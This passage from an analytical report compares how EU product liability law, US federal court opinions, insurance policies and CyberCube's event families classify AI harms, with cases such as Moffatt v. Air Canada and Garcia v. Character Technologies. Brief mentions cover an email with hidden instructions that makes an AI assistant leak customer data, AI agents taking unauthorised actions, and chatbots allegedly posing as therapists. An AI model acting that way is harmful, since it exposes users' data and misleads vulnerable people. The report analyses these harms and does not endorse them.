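Moffatt's overpayment to Air Canada would not qualify under the directive, because Moffatt lost only money. Under similar rules, the Baltimore student could claim for an injury from the handcuffs or a diagnosed psychological condition, but not for the detention itself. Harm from a biased hiring tool or a chatbot's false accusation would normally fall outside the directive too, though victims could still claim under other national laws. The OECD's definition of an incident would cover all of these events.

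Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve other states had drafts. Germany's Bundestag then scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law puts it into effect, so Austrian claimants may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

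After a recent correction to its text, the new directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An AI system already on sale by then stays under the 1985 directive unless a software update or its own continuous learning substantially modifies it, in which case it counts as a new product. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold for the presumptions that help claimants, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

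The European Commission will set up a public database of judgments under the directive. Member states are only required to publish final judgments from appeal courts and highest courts, so the database will leave out settlements and most cases that end at trial.

### What reaches a US federal court opinion

The best available count of AI disputes in U.S. federal courts comes from *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026). In April 2026, the researchers searched the government's GovInfo repository for opinions (judges' written explanations of their rulings) that mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning in the first ten pages. One researcher read all 727 results and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 opinions from 2006 to 2026.

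To sort the opinions, the researchers began with a list of AI policy problems by the legal scholar Ryan Calo. Some of his categories were nearly useless for lawsuits, because the researchers found no litigation about safety certification and very little about AI taking people's jobs. They revised the categories in five rounds, reading ten opinions each time, and then had GPT-5 label the rest.

Two people checked another 50 randomly selected opinions. The study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for topics and 0.94 for the technologies and parties. These scores are high, but it is unclear whether they measure the two people's agreement with each other or with the model. A random sample of 50 would contain only about two discrimination opinions, so the check provides very little evidence of how well the model identified them.

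The study calculates percentages from two different totals, 559 opinions in its text and 469 in its summary table. The table's percentages match the text's counts for six of the seven topics. The exception is AI in legal proceedings, which covers disputes over AI as a tool of litigation, such as court filings with fabricated citations. The text counts 217 of these opinions, while the table implies 127. That difference of 90 accounts for the entire gap between the two totals. The table may be left over from an earlier version of the data.

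Neither base is ideal for a comparison with AI incidents, because most opinions about AI in legal proceedings concern how somebody prepared a document for the court, and the underlying lawsuit can be about anything. Yu and Hutson leave these opinions out when they count technologies and parties, which gives a base of 342. The last column uses the same base for topics.

| Topic | Opinions | Share of 559 | Share in the study's table (469) | Share of 342 |
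|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 38.8% | 27.1% | Excluded |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | 28.8% | 39.5% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | 18.3% | 25.1% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | 9.2% | 12.6% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| Justice and equity | 22 | 3.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| Anti-competition | 18 | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.3% |

The "harmful conduct" category covers negligence, defamation and other torts, and the "justice and equity" category covers discrimination. Corporations were the defendants in 77 per cent of the 342 opinions. Individuals were the plaintiffs in 44 per cent and corporations in 40 per cent. In 136 of the opinions, the text described the AI too generally for the researchers to tell what kind it was, which makes court opinions a poor source for learning why AI systems fail.

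### How well the comparison with incidents holds up

Yu and Hutson compared these topics with incidents in a March 2026 copy of the AIID, using the categories of the MIT risk taxonomy. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up 147 incidents, or 14.88 per cent, compared with 3.9 or 4.7 per cent of opinions. The closest category to intellectual property, "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", had two incidents, or 0.20 per cent. System safety, failures and limitations accounted for 26.42 per cent of incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale for 8.50 per cent. Neither category had a clear counterpart in the opinions.

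Incidents are nearly four times as likely as opinions to be about discrimination if the base is 559 opinions, but only 2.3 times as likely on the better base of 342. Only 22 opinions are in the category, so a few errors could noticeably change the result. Ten more discrimination opinions would raise the share to 9.4 per cent. Some may well be missing, because the search would not find an opinion that referred only to an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system", and lawsuits over hiring or welfare software often use such terms.

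Yu and Hutson's main explanation is that plaintiffs often have to prove discriminatory intent, which is very hard when an opaque system makes the decision. This is true of equal protection claims under the US Constitution. It is less convincing for employment, where federal law also allows claims over unequal results. *Mobley v. Workday* is testing such a claim against a maker of hiring software. Cost probably matters too, as does lack of evidence, since a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved.

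The contrast in intellectual property arises mostly because the two collections have different admission tests. The AIID's editors do not normally record the collection of training data as an incident, so a copyright suit over training will rarely have a matching record. Many of the lawsuits also aren't about harm from AI. Of the 135 intellectual property opinions, 57 involved one owner of AI technology suing another, and 39 involved an owner suing a user, typically over patents, trademarks or trade secrets. Only 29 were claims against AI owners by people or companies affected by AI, such as music publishers whose lyrics had gone into training data. Those 29 are 8.5 per cent of all 342 opinions, compared with 39.5 per cent for the full 135.

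Courts do consider system failures, even though the MIT category for them has no legal counterpart. That category describes what went wrong with a system, while a cause of action describes what the defendant did and what the plaintiff suffered. One opinion under harmful conduct concerns an Uber passenger who was sexually assaulted. Uber's machine-learning model had flagged the ride as high-risk, but the company neither changed the driver nor warned the passenger. An incident editor might reasonably classify this case as a safety failure.

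The legal categories would hide an alignment failure in the same way. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that when an AI agent gets into a computer system, a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under federal hacking law. Techdirt notes that deciding which person is the hard part. Once a court has identified that person as the defendant, it may not need to find out why the agent acted as it did.

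Data protection makes up 7.69 per cent of the 559 opinions, and the MIT category of privacy and security makes up the same share of incidents. The match is a coincidence. The MIT category includes leaks of confidential business information and private facts that a system infers about people, while many of the lawsuits are about scanning faces without consent. The shares also differ if the base is 342 opinions, which raises data protection to 12.6 per cent.

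All these comparisons depend on a single coder, who matched MIT categories to legal topics by reading their descriptions. Nobody measured whether a second coder would have made the same matches. The populations also differ, since the AIID takes incidents worldwide and the opinions come only from US federal courts. The incident percentages imply a total of about 988 incidents, but the database held 1,460 by mid-2026. The study does not explain the difference, though many incidents may have had no MIT label.

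Federal opinions are also a narrow part of the legal record. State courts hear most ordinary injury and defamation claims in the United States. *Starbuck v. Google* is in state court, as is the suit reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The plaintiff in the second suit alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice caused him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Settlements usually leave no opinion on the merits. Cen and colleagues found that defendants often settled after a court ordered disclosure and the evidence revealed clear flaws. If that pattern is general, some of the best-documented failures are among the least likely to appear in a judgment.

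Other harms never lead to a lawsuit because complaints are enough to get the tool withdrawn. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) covers 31 US records of medical AI, 12 from litigation trackers and 19 from the AIAAIC repository. Eleven of the 12 litigation entries concerned decisions by health insurers or state governments, and none of the 31 records involved a claim against a doctor. When tools for doctors performed badly, the companies or hospitals often withdrew them after the doctors complained. Patients whose insurer had used AI to refuse treatment lacked that influence and had to sue.

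Mansi and Riedl call the 12 entries 12 legal cases, but two of the lawsuits appear in both trackers, so there are only ten. Yu and Hutson count opinions, so a lawsuit with four written rulings can weigh four times as much as a lawsuit with one.

Yu and Hutson conclude that federal court outcomes depend less on where AI does harm than on which harms existing law recognises. This is plausible, and the filters described above support it, but the paper's counts do not test it directly. They record what the opinions were about but not who won or how many claims failed because of lack of standing, Section 230 or an arbitration clause.

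### Several claims from one event

Plaintiffs rarely rely on a single cause of action. If one claim fails because an element is missing, another may survive, and different claims can offer different remedies or reach different defendants. In *Black v. First Impression Interactive*, the plaintiff received automated calls with an AI-generated voice and alleged both invasion of privacy, a tort, and a violation of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal statute on unwanted calls.

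Yu and Hutson list consumer protection as the main topic of 86 opinions, but they count 118 in which corporate defendants faced consumer protection claims. At least 32 of those 118 must be listed under other topics, so a count of main topics understates how often plaintiffs use a particular law.

The Baltimore false alarm over a bag of chips is a single incident in the AIID, but it could produce a similar spread of claims. The student might sue the detector's maker for defective design and the police for a civil rights violation. The school district might also have a claim against the maker if the maker's advertising exaggerated the system's accuracy.

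Plaintiffs also tend to sue over something that happened well before the harm they care about. A person arrested because of a false facial recognition match would need to show how the error arose, who was responsible and that it led to the arrest. Suing a company for scanning someone's face without permission is much easier under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, because the plaintiff has to prove the scan and the lack of proper consent, and can recover an amount set by statute without proving financial loss. Of the 25 opinions about biometric technology in the study, 23 raised privacy issues.

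Courts can also decide claims about marketing without reconstructing why an AI system made a particular decision, because they can compare what a company said about its AI with what it actually had. About 14 of the opinions involved investors who alleged securities fraud or misleading statements about what an AI product could do. Regulators have brought similar cases, including one in which a court found that Click Profit had made false or unsubstantiated claims about using AI to pick profitable products.

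Yu and Hutson argue that this encourages companies to improve their disclosures more than their systems. It also affects what anyone can learn from the lawsuits. A researcher who used federal opinions on facial recognition to estimate how often it identifies the wrong person would mostly be counting disputes about consent.

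## How insurance policies sort AI losses

A company sued over an AI system will usually ask its insurer to pay for its lawyers and any damages. The insurer decides based on the policy they agreed to beforehand. Two companies with different policies can therefore suffer the same loss from the same AI product and find that only one of them is covered, whereas an incident database applies one definition to everyone.

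Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which can pass a whole defective batch before anyone notices. Suppose the batch is 3,000 electric kettles with loose lids, and 40 buyers scald themselves and sue the manufacturer. The manufacturer's insurer has to work out which policy applies, whether it covers this kind of injury, whether the timing meets the policy's terms, whether an exclusion applies, how many occurrences there were and how much to pay.

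### Which policy applies

Most large companies hold several policies. The table gives the usual triggers in simplified form, since the wording varies between insurers.

| Policy | What usually triggers it | An AI loss it might cover | A likely argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability (CGL) | Accidental bodily injury or property damage to others during the policy period, or a listed offence such as libel or false arrest | A kettle that an AI system inspected scalds a buyer | Whether the injury was an accident |
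| Errors and omissions (E&O) | A claim, made during the policy period, that faulty professional or technology services caused a loss | A consultant's report relies on sources that a chatbot invented | Whether the AI's work was part of the insured service |
| Cyber | A security failure, data breach or system outage | Instructions hidden in an email make an AI assistant leak customer data | Whether the email counts as unauthorised access |
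| Crime | Theft or fraud that directly costs the company money | An employee pays a fraudster after a deepfake video call | Whether AI-generated content is a "direct" communication |
| Directors and officers (D&O) | A claim, made during the policy period, that managers ran the company wrongfully | Investors allege that managers exaggerated what the company's AI could do | Whether the managers knew that they were making false statements |
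| Employment practices | A claim, made during the policy period, by a worker or job applicant over discrimination or similar treatment | A hiring tool rejects older applicants | Whether the policy covers the tool's maker or only the employer |

The scalded buyers have bodily injuries, so the manufacturer would claim on its general liability policy. That policy would not normally pay to recall the other kettles, because a recall is a first-party loss. If the manufacturer then sued the supplier of the vision system, the supplier would claim on its own E&O policy. One bad batch can lead to claims on two companies' policies, even if an incident database records it only once.

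Some losses fit more than one of a company's policies. According to the law firm Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), privacy claims over biometric technology may fall under cyber, technology E&O or general liability cover. Supply chain disruption caused by a logistics platform's failure may fall under cyber or property cover.

Insurance coverage depends more on the kind of injury than on the kind of AI failure. Moffatt lost only money because of Air Canada's chatbot, so a general liability policy would not have covered the claim even if it had expressly named chatbots. A claim for the Baltimore student's detention might qualify, because general liability policies usually list false arrest as a covered offence. The EU's product liability rules would exclude that claim.

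### Dates and accidents

General liability policies usually apply to injuries that happen while the policy is in force, even if the victim sues later. According to a legal treatise quoted by CLM, an association for claims professionals, the timing depends on when the victim suffered the damage, not on when someone did something wrong. E&O, D&O and employment policies are usually "claims-made", meaning the claim must arrive during the policy period.

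Suppose an engineer miscalibrated the vision system in November 2025, a kettle scalded a buyer in March 2026 and the buyer sued in 2027. The manufacturer's general liability insurer would look at the 2026 policy. If the manufacturer sued its supplier in 2027, the supplier's E&O insurer would look at the 2027 claims-made policy. Neither insurer would use the year of the mistake. The incident's date in the AI Incident Database would normally be the day of the scalding, so the database's annual figures match general liability policies more closely than claims-made ones.

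A general liability policy also requires an "occurrence", which it defines as an accident. That requirement decided *Hartford Casualty v. Instagram* in February 2026. Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta of designing its platforms to be addictive to children. The Delaware Superior Court ruled that a group of insurers had no duty to defend the company, according to Law360's *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* (2026). Many of the plaintiffs alleged negligence, but the court looked at the conduct they described instead of the name of the claim. It found that Meta had deliberately built features to maximise engagement, so there was no accident.

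The ruling is limited in scope. Husch Blackwell's *Insurers Not Obligated to Defend Meta in Youth Social Media Lawsuits* explains that the court applied California law to the complaints as they then stood. The court also didn't consider any exclusion for intentional conduct, a lawyer notes in an article on Perkins Coie's website (2026). The lawyer objects that insurers have often had to cover deliberate conduct that nobody meant to be harmful.

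That objection has some force, because every manufacturer designs its products on purpose. The kettle maker deliberately bought an AI vision system but didn't want it to pass loose lids. According to the plaintiffs, Meta's features did what their designers wanted. If other courts distinguish intended from unintended behaviour in this way, insurers would have a stronger case for refusing to defend the maker of a chatbot that held users' attention as intended than the maker of one that pursued some aim of its own, which would be an alignment failure. Plaintiffs could blur this distinction by alleging that the developer knew about the behaviour and released the model anyway.

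There is no settled rule for chatbots yet. Saxe Doernberger & Vita's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, written after a lawsuit over Google's Gemini, lists among the open questions whether harm from AI is an "occurrence" and whether a user's suicide breaks the chain of causation.

### Counting occurrences

If the scaldings were accidents, the insurer still has to count them. Most US courts use the cause test, which counts the causes of the damage. A minority are said to use the effect test, which counts the resulting injuries or claims. IRMI's *Is an Occurrence the Bodily Injury or Property Damage* describes one event that damages the vehicles of two dozen motorists. Most courts would count one occurrence, while courts using the effect test would count 24.

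The number of occurrences changes how much the insurer pays because policies set limits and deductibles for each occurrence, according to a guide by the law firm Simpson Thacher. Suppose the kettle maker's policy has a deductible of $10,000 per occurrence, and the insurer pays whatever exceeds it, up to $1 million per occurrence and $2 million overall.

| Damages for each of the 40 buyers | Total damages | Insurer pays for one occurrence | Insurer pays for 40 occurrences |
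|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $320,000 | $310,000 | $0 |
| $50,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,600,000 |

If the 40 injuries are small, the manufacturer wants them counted as one occurrence so that it pays only one deductible. If they are large, it wants them counted as 40 so that the limit for a single occurrence doesn't cap the total. An insurer's records could show no payment for 40 injuries because each fell below the deductible.

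The Supreme Court of South Carolina considered a very similar problem in *Owners Insurance v. Salmonsen* (text published by FindLaw). It had to decide whether each sale of a defective product was a separate occurrence or the whole distribution was one. Counting each sale separately would have made the policy's overall limit of $2 million available. The court counted the distribution as one occurrence, which suggests that the kettles would also count as one.

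But the cause test doesn't always give a single occurrence, because a court first has to choose the relevant cause. In *Koikos v. Travelers*, a 2003 case discussed in IRMI's *Variations on a Theme*, two shooting victims sued a restaurant owner for negligence. The Florida Supreme Court counted the shootings separately instead of treating the owner's failure to provide security as the one cause. Courts often find several occurrences under the cause test, according to Coverage Opinions, a newsletter on insurance law. A lawyer for the kettle maker could argue that each loose lid was the immediate cause of a separate accident.

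The AI Incident Database's rule for variants is somewhat like the cause test. Counting victims, as Mengesha and colleagues did for chatbots and self-harm, is closer to the effect test.

Errors and omissions (E&O) policies often contain aggregation clauses, which combine "related" errors into one loss. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that courts have traditionally looked for unity of time and place to decide whether errors are related, a test that means little for software. They suggest that policies should specify, for example, whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset are a single loss. That would help only if someone could trace the hallucinations to the dataset, and without technical logs an insurer may be unable to tell whether two wrong answers had a common cause.

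These rules apply only within one company's policy. If a fault in a widely used AI model harmed the customers of 500 companies, insurers would face at least 500 claims under separate policies, even if each company's losses counted as one occurrence. Leung and colleagues regard this concentration of risk as the only new insurability problem in AI, because insurance depends on most policyholders not having losses at the same time. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have over 80 per cent of the business market for AI models. They recommend that insurers exclude failures of these suppliers' models from ordinary policies for now and cover them separately.

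### Silent AI coverage

Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI. Silent AI coverage is cover for an AI-related loss under a policy that neither names nor excludes AI. The kettle maker's ordinary policy would cover a scald in this way, because a scald is a bodily injury whether a person or a machine inspected the lid.

The term "silent AI" comes from "silent cyber". After the NotPetya malware attack in 2017, insurers faced claims for cyber losses under policies not written with cyberattacks in mind. Leung and colleagues recount that Lloyd's of London then required property reinsurance contracts to state by 2020 whether they covered cyber losses. They argue that silent AI is less clear-cut because AI may have caused the loss, been used to cause it, been the product that failed or merely been part of the background.

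Trout and colleagues describe four problems with silent cover. Insurers have not priced the risk, neither side knows in advance who would win a dispute, managers can't see how much AI risk they hold, and nobody builds expertise because AI losses are scattered across departments. Exclusions deal with the first two problems but not the last two, since an insurer that refuses AI claims learns little about them.

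People who sell AI insurance disagree about how much silent cover there is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for a company that sells AI cover, places most of insurers' exposure to AI agents in existing policies. A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, produced with MIT and Testudo, which also sells AI cover, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that hallucinations, algorithmic bias and model drift fall outside standard policies, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026).

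Much of the disagreement comes from sorting losses by type of AI failure. Under ordinary policies, whether a hallucination is covered depends on the loss it causes. A hallucination that leads to an injury may well be covered by a general liability policy, and one that makes a professional give bad advice may be covered by errors and omissions (E&O) insurance. If a hallucination only disrupts the company's own business, no liability policy covers it, and first-party cover may not either.

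### The new exclusions

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk and drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced forms that exclude generative AI. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces the text of three:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The last category contains the listed offences, such as libel.
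- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate form of cover for products and completed work.

All three endorsements are optional. A kettle maker whose policy included CG 40 48 would still be covered for scalds, but CG 40 47 could remove that cover.

Whether CG 40 47 did so would depend first on its definition of generative AI, which covers a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. Few engineers would call a camera that passes or rejects lids generative, but an insurer could argue that "pass" is a response. Trout and colleagues call the definition "fairly measured" and object mainly that it lumps chatbots together with agents that take actions. "Fairly measured" seems too generous, because "responses" could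 bring in many older systems that only classify.

A fixed script would fall outside the definition because it hasn't learned from data. Rivers didn't need to decide whether Air Canada's chatbot used AI, but an insurer that relied on this exclusion would have to. If the chatbot had libelled a passenger instead of misstating a fare, Air Canada's cover could have depended on the answer.

The second uncertainty is how strong a connection "arising out of" requires. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may apply when AI is only one contributing factor. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, goes further, suggesting that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, whom Rosanes quotes, adds that the AI-assisted work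 must have contributed to the claim. Under that condition, a builder who used a chatbot to estimate the cost of paint should not lose cover when a wall collapses.

Courts may also limit the exclusions. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* explains that courts generally interpret cover broadly and exclusions narrowly, and that an insurer may have to defend a lawsuit that mixes AI and non-AI allegations. If the kettle buyers alleged that the lids were badly designed as well as badly inspected, the insurer might have to pay for a defence.

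Some insurers use wording that is harder to narrow. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the insured company's actual or alleged use of generative AI, so a plaintiff's unproven allegation would be enough to trigger it. But this exclusion is narrower than ISO's in one respect, because it applies only to the insured company's use, while ISO's doesn't specify whose AI must be involved. A supplier's AI could therefore leave the kettle maker without cover under CG 40 47 but perhaps not under the other wording.

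The insurer W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. It applies to the use and development of AI, and even to a failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The exclusion may affect more AI lawsuits than the ISO forms do, because many AI lawsuits are about financial loss or company statements, which general liability policies rarely cover.

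No court appears to have ruled on the ISO forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was still no bellwether case on AI exclusions. She expects the first disputes to concern E&O and D&O policies. Lyons was still writing about future disputes in December. Rulings take time because an insurer has to add the form to a policy, an injury has to happen under that policy, and the insurer has to refuse a claim before anyone can ask a court what the words mean. *Hartford Casualty v. Instagram* doesn't help interpret the forms because it was about the meaning of an accident.

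### What the filing counts measure

The most detailed figures on AI exclusions come from Trades Coverage, a licensed insurance seller and marketplace. It searched state insurance filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Rosanes reports that 3,955 of the records concerned types of cover that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. Trades Coverage sells insurance to contractors, so it has an interest in drawing attention to gaps in their cover.

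These are state-level records, so an insurer that files the same form in 40 states could account for 40 of them. A filing also permits an insurer to use a form but doesn't require it to. A month later, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) repeated the figure of 2,369. Its headline may be true, because a single filing by a large insurer could reach many thousands of customers, but the number of filings doesn't show how many policies include the exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

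The same article by Rosanes names Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG as insurers that had filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April. Such large insurers could quickly make the exclusions common. But McMullin points out that they have a reason to hold back, because customers who use AI everywhere may prefer a competitor's policy without the exclusion.

### A map of what insurers say they cover

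Affirmative AI coverage explicitly covers AI-related loss. Some insurers add it to existing policies, and others sell it separately. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, bought a policy that covers hallucinations, privacy problems and "unauthorized actions" by its agents, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities*. Covering unauthorised actions comes closer to insuring an alignment failure than anything in an ordinary policy, although an agent could also take such an action because a hacker had manipulated it.

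*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, by Leung and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to map this market. It pairs 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, giving 1,430 pairs. Three people independently classified each pair as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position. They found no public position for 969 pairs. Of the remaining 461, 52.7 per cent were affirmative, 27.5 per cent silent and 19.7 per cent excluded.

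These percentages are based on insurers' public statements rather than their contracts. If a product page mentioned hallucinations, the coders marked hallucinations as covered without seeing the policy. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that this makes 52.7 per cent an upper limit and that a study of contracts would find much less affirmative cover.

The choice of products also affects the result. Fourteen of the 26 were AI policies or AI additions to other policies, and only six were ordinary types of insurance. General liability insurance appears only through its exclusions, so the figures leave out the kettle maker's silent cover. Each combination counts equally, however many customers the product has. The study therefore can't show that half of AI risk is insured, or even that half of the insurance market accepts it.

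Leung and colleagues treat the ISO forms especially cautiously. The coders marked only three of the 55 threats as excluded, though Leung and colleagues accept that a literal reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more. Their rule was to mark every threat that such wording would capture, and they marked 39 for Berkley's absolute exclusion. If the ISO forms also excluded 39 threats, and the extra 36 came from combinations that now have no position, affirmative positions would fall to 48.9 per cent of the total and would no longer outnumber all the others combined.

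Insurers specialise in different AI risks. Munich Re focuses on model drift, Armilla on hallucinations and Coalition on deepfakes. Their choices don't follow the number of known incidents. In a companion paper, Leung and colleagues compared the same threats with 3,054 public incidents. They found no incidents of model drift, although seven affirmative products covered it. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may still be common, but journalists are unlikely to report a gradual decline in accuracy as an event. An insurer can measure that decline under a contract.

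### CyberCube's six event families

CyberCube, which sells risk analytics to insurers, sorts AI losses by how they come about. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, divides them into six "event families".

| Family | What goes wrong | One of CyberCube's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Media, regulatory and protected information | The AI's design or data creates legal liability | Authors sue Anthropic over pirated books |
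| 2. Output generation failure | The AI gives a person bad information | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* |
| 3. Automated decision failure | The AI makes a bad decision | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* |
| 4. AI physical perils | A bad decision has physical consequences | A fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot |
| 5. Adversarial exploitation | Someone uses AI to exploit people or machines | The deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup |
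| 6. Supply chain and dependency failure | An AI supplier's system fails or becomes unavailable | The temporary withdrawal of an Anthropic model |

The families do not correspond to policy types. The kettle case would probably belong to family 4, because the vision system made a bad decision that led to physical injuries. Libel by a chatbot would belong to family 2, although the same general liability policy might cover both. Intent affects the classification only in some cases. An employee's accidental leak of secrets to a public chatbot belongs in family 1 and a malicious leak in family 5, but family 4 includes both accidents and deliberate attacks.

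Families 2 and 3 are the hardest to tell apart because their lists of failures are almost identical. Both include hallucinations, bias, defamation and leaks of confidential data. Laux and colleagues separate them by whether the AI has "the autonomy to act and decide" or only produces output that a person can choose to act on. A hiring tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter would be in family 2, and one that rejects them itself would be in family 3. The distinction makes little practical difference if the recruiter always follows the ranking.

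By this test, CyberCube has put the Air Canada case in the wrong family. The chatbot gave Moffatt incorrect information, and Moffatt chose to buy the tickets. The chatbot appears to have had no power to grant the discount, which Air Canada's staff later refused. The case belongs in family 2 because a human decision followed the bad output.

The mistake may come from CyberCube's summary, which describes the chatbot as offering a refund that the airline was liable to honour. Rivers awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation rather than enforcing an offer. If the chatbot had made a binding offer, one could reasonably call that a decision on the airline's behalf.

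This error could lead an insurer that relied on the families to misjudge what its policies cover. Laux and colleagues provide a blank grid in which each insurer marks whether its cyber, E&O, general liability and other policies cover each family, exclude it or leave the matter unclear. Suppose an insurer's E&O policy covered bad information but excluded automated decisions. Staff who followed CyberCube's example would mark a claim like Moffatt's as excluded, even though it would be covered under CyberCube's own definition.

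## Four events classified under every scheme

The AI Incident Database lists a teenager's death, a fraud of about $25 million, a court brief that cited invented cases and a lawsuit over hiring software. Journalists and lawyers have written about all four at length, so a lack of information doesn't explain why other schemes classify them so differently. No insurance outcome appears to be public for any of them, so the usual policy wording is the best guide to what an insurer would pay.

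### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, began using Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. He became attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* lists wrongful death, product liability, negligence and unfair business practices among her claims.

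In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Character.AI had argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech, but she was not prepared to accept that so early in the case. She allowed the product liability claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. She thereby avoided a general ruling on whether software is a product.

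The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court then dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the companies settled five cases in four states together. The companies settled before any court had decided whether the app was defective or whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

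The AI Incident Database's *Incident 826* carries the date of the death and has 38 reports attached, including the complaint. Its machine-assigned MIT label is "Overreliance and unsafe use", with AI as the main cause and the outcome as unintentional. The label describes how Setzer used the chatbot, whereas the lawsuit blamed the companies for a product without adequate safeguards. Both descriptions could be accurate, but a developer who saw only the label might add a warning for users, while one who read the complaint might redesign the product. The record does not list Google as a developer, although Google was a defendant and joined the settlement.

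Setzer's death appears in a second AI Incident Database (AIID) record, *Incident 951*, which is about Character.AI chatbots that allegedly posed as licensed therapists. The record draws on his case and that of a 17-year-old in Texas. The editors' note links it to the two earlier records, but a program that only counts records would miss the overlap.

The OECD's monitor has at least four records of the same death:

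- OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024), from November 2024, lists physical harm (death) and psychological harm.
- OECD's *14-Year-Old’s Suicide Linked to Character.AI Chatbot* (2024), from four weeks later, adds reputational and economic harm.
- OECD's *AI Chatbot Incident Spurs Calls for App Store Accountability* (2025), from May 2025, lists psychological harm and harm to human rights, but not death.
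- OECD's *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (2025), from October 2025, also covers the suicide of a 16-year-old.

Two more OECD records probably cover Setzer's case. *AI Chatbot Encourages Suicide, Prompting Parental Outcry Over Online Safety* (2026) does not name the 14-year-old, but the details match. *AI Chatbots Spark Concerns Over Teen Safety and Mental Health* (2025) is broader and includes an article about Garcia's lawsuit.

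The May 2025 record lacks a death label because it began with an opinion article in The Hill about regulating app stores. Three weeks later, the system added about 30 articles about Judge Conway's ruling. The step that merges late coverage into existing records had put them in a record about app stores rather than in either of two earlier records about the death. The record's machine-written explanation mentions that the chatbot contributed to a child's death, but anyone who downloaded only the harm types would not know that.

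Laux and colleagues put Garcia's lawsuit in CyberCube's family for output generation failure, which they call "non-physical". The word describes what the AI did, which was produce text, but the loss was a death, which insurers treat as bodily injury however it came about. An insurer that used "non-physical" to decide which policy applies might look first at E&O cover, which often excludes bodily injury. A wrongful death claim fits more naturally under general liability.

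A general liability insurer could still dispute coverage. Its best argument would probably be the one that succeeded against Meta in *Hartford Casualty v. Instagram*, that the company deliberately designed its product to hold users' attention, so there was no accident. It could not rely on ISO's generative AI exclusions, because Setzer died almost two years before those forms existed. Any cover Character Technologies had for his death under such a policy would very likely have been silent.

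### The Arup deepfake fraud

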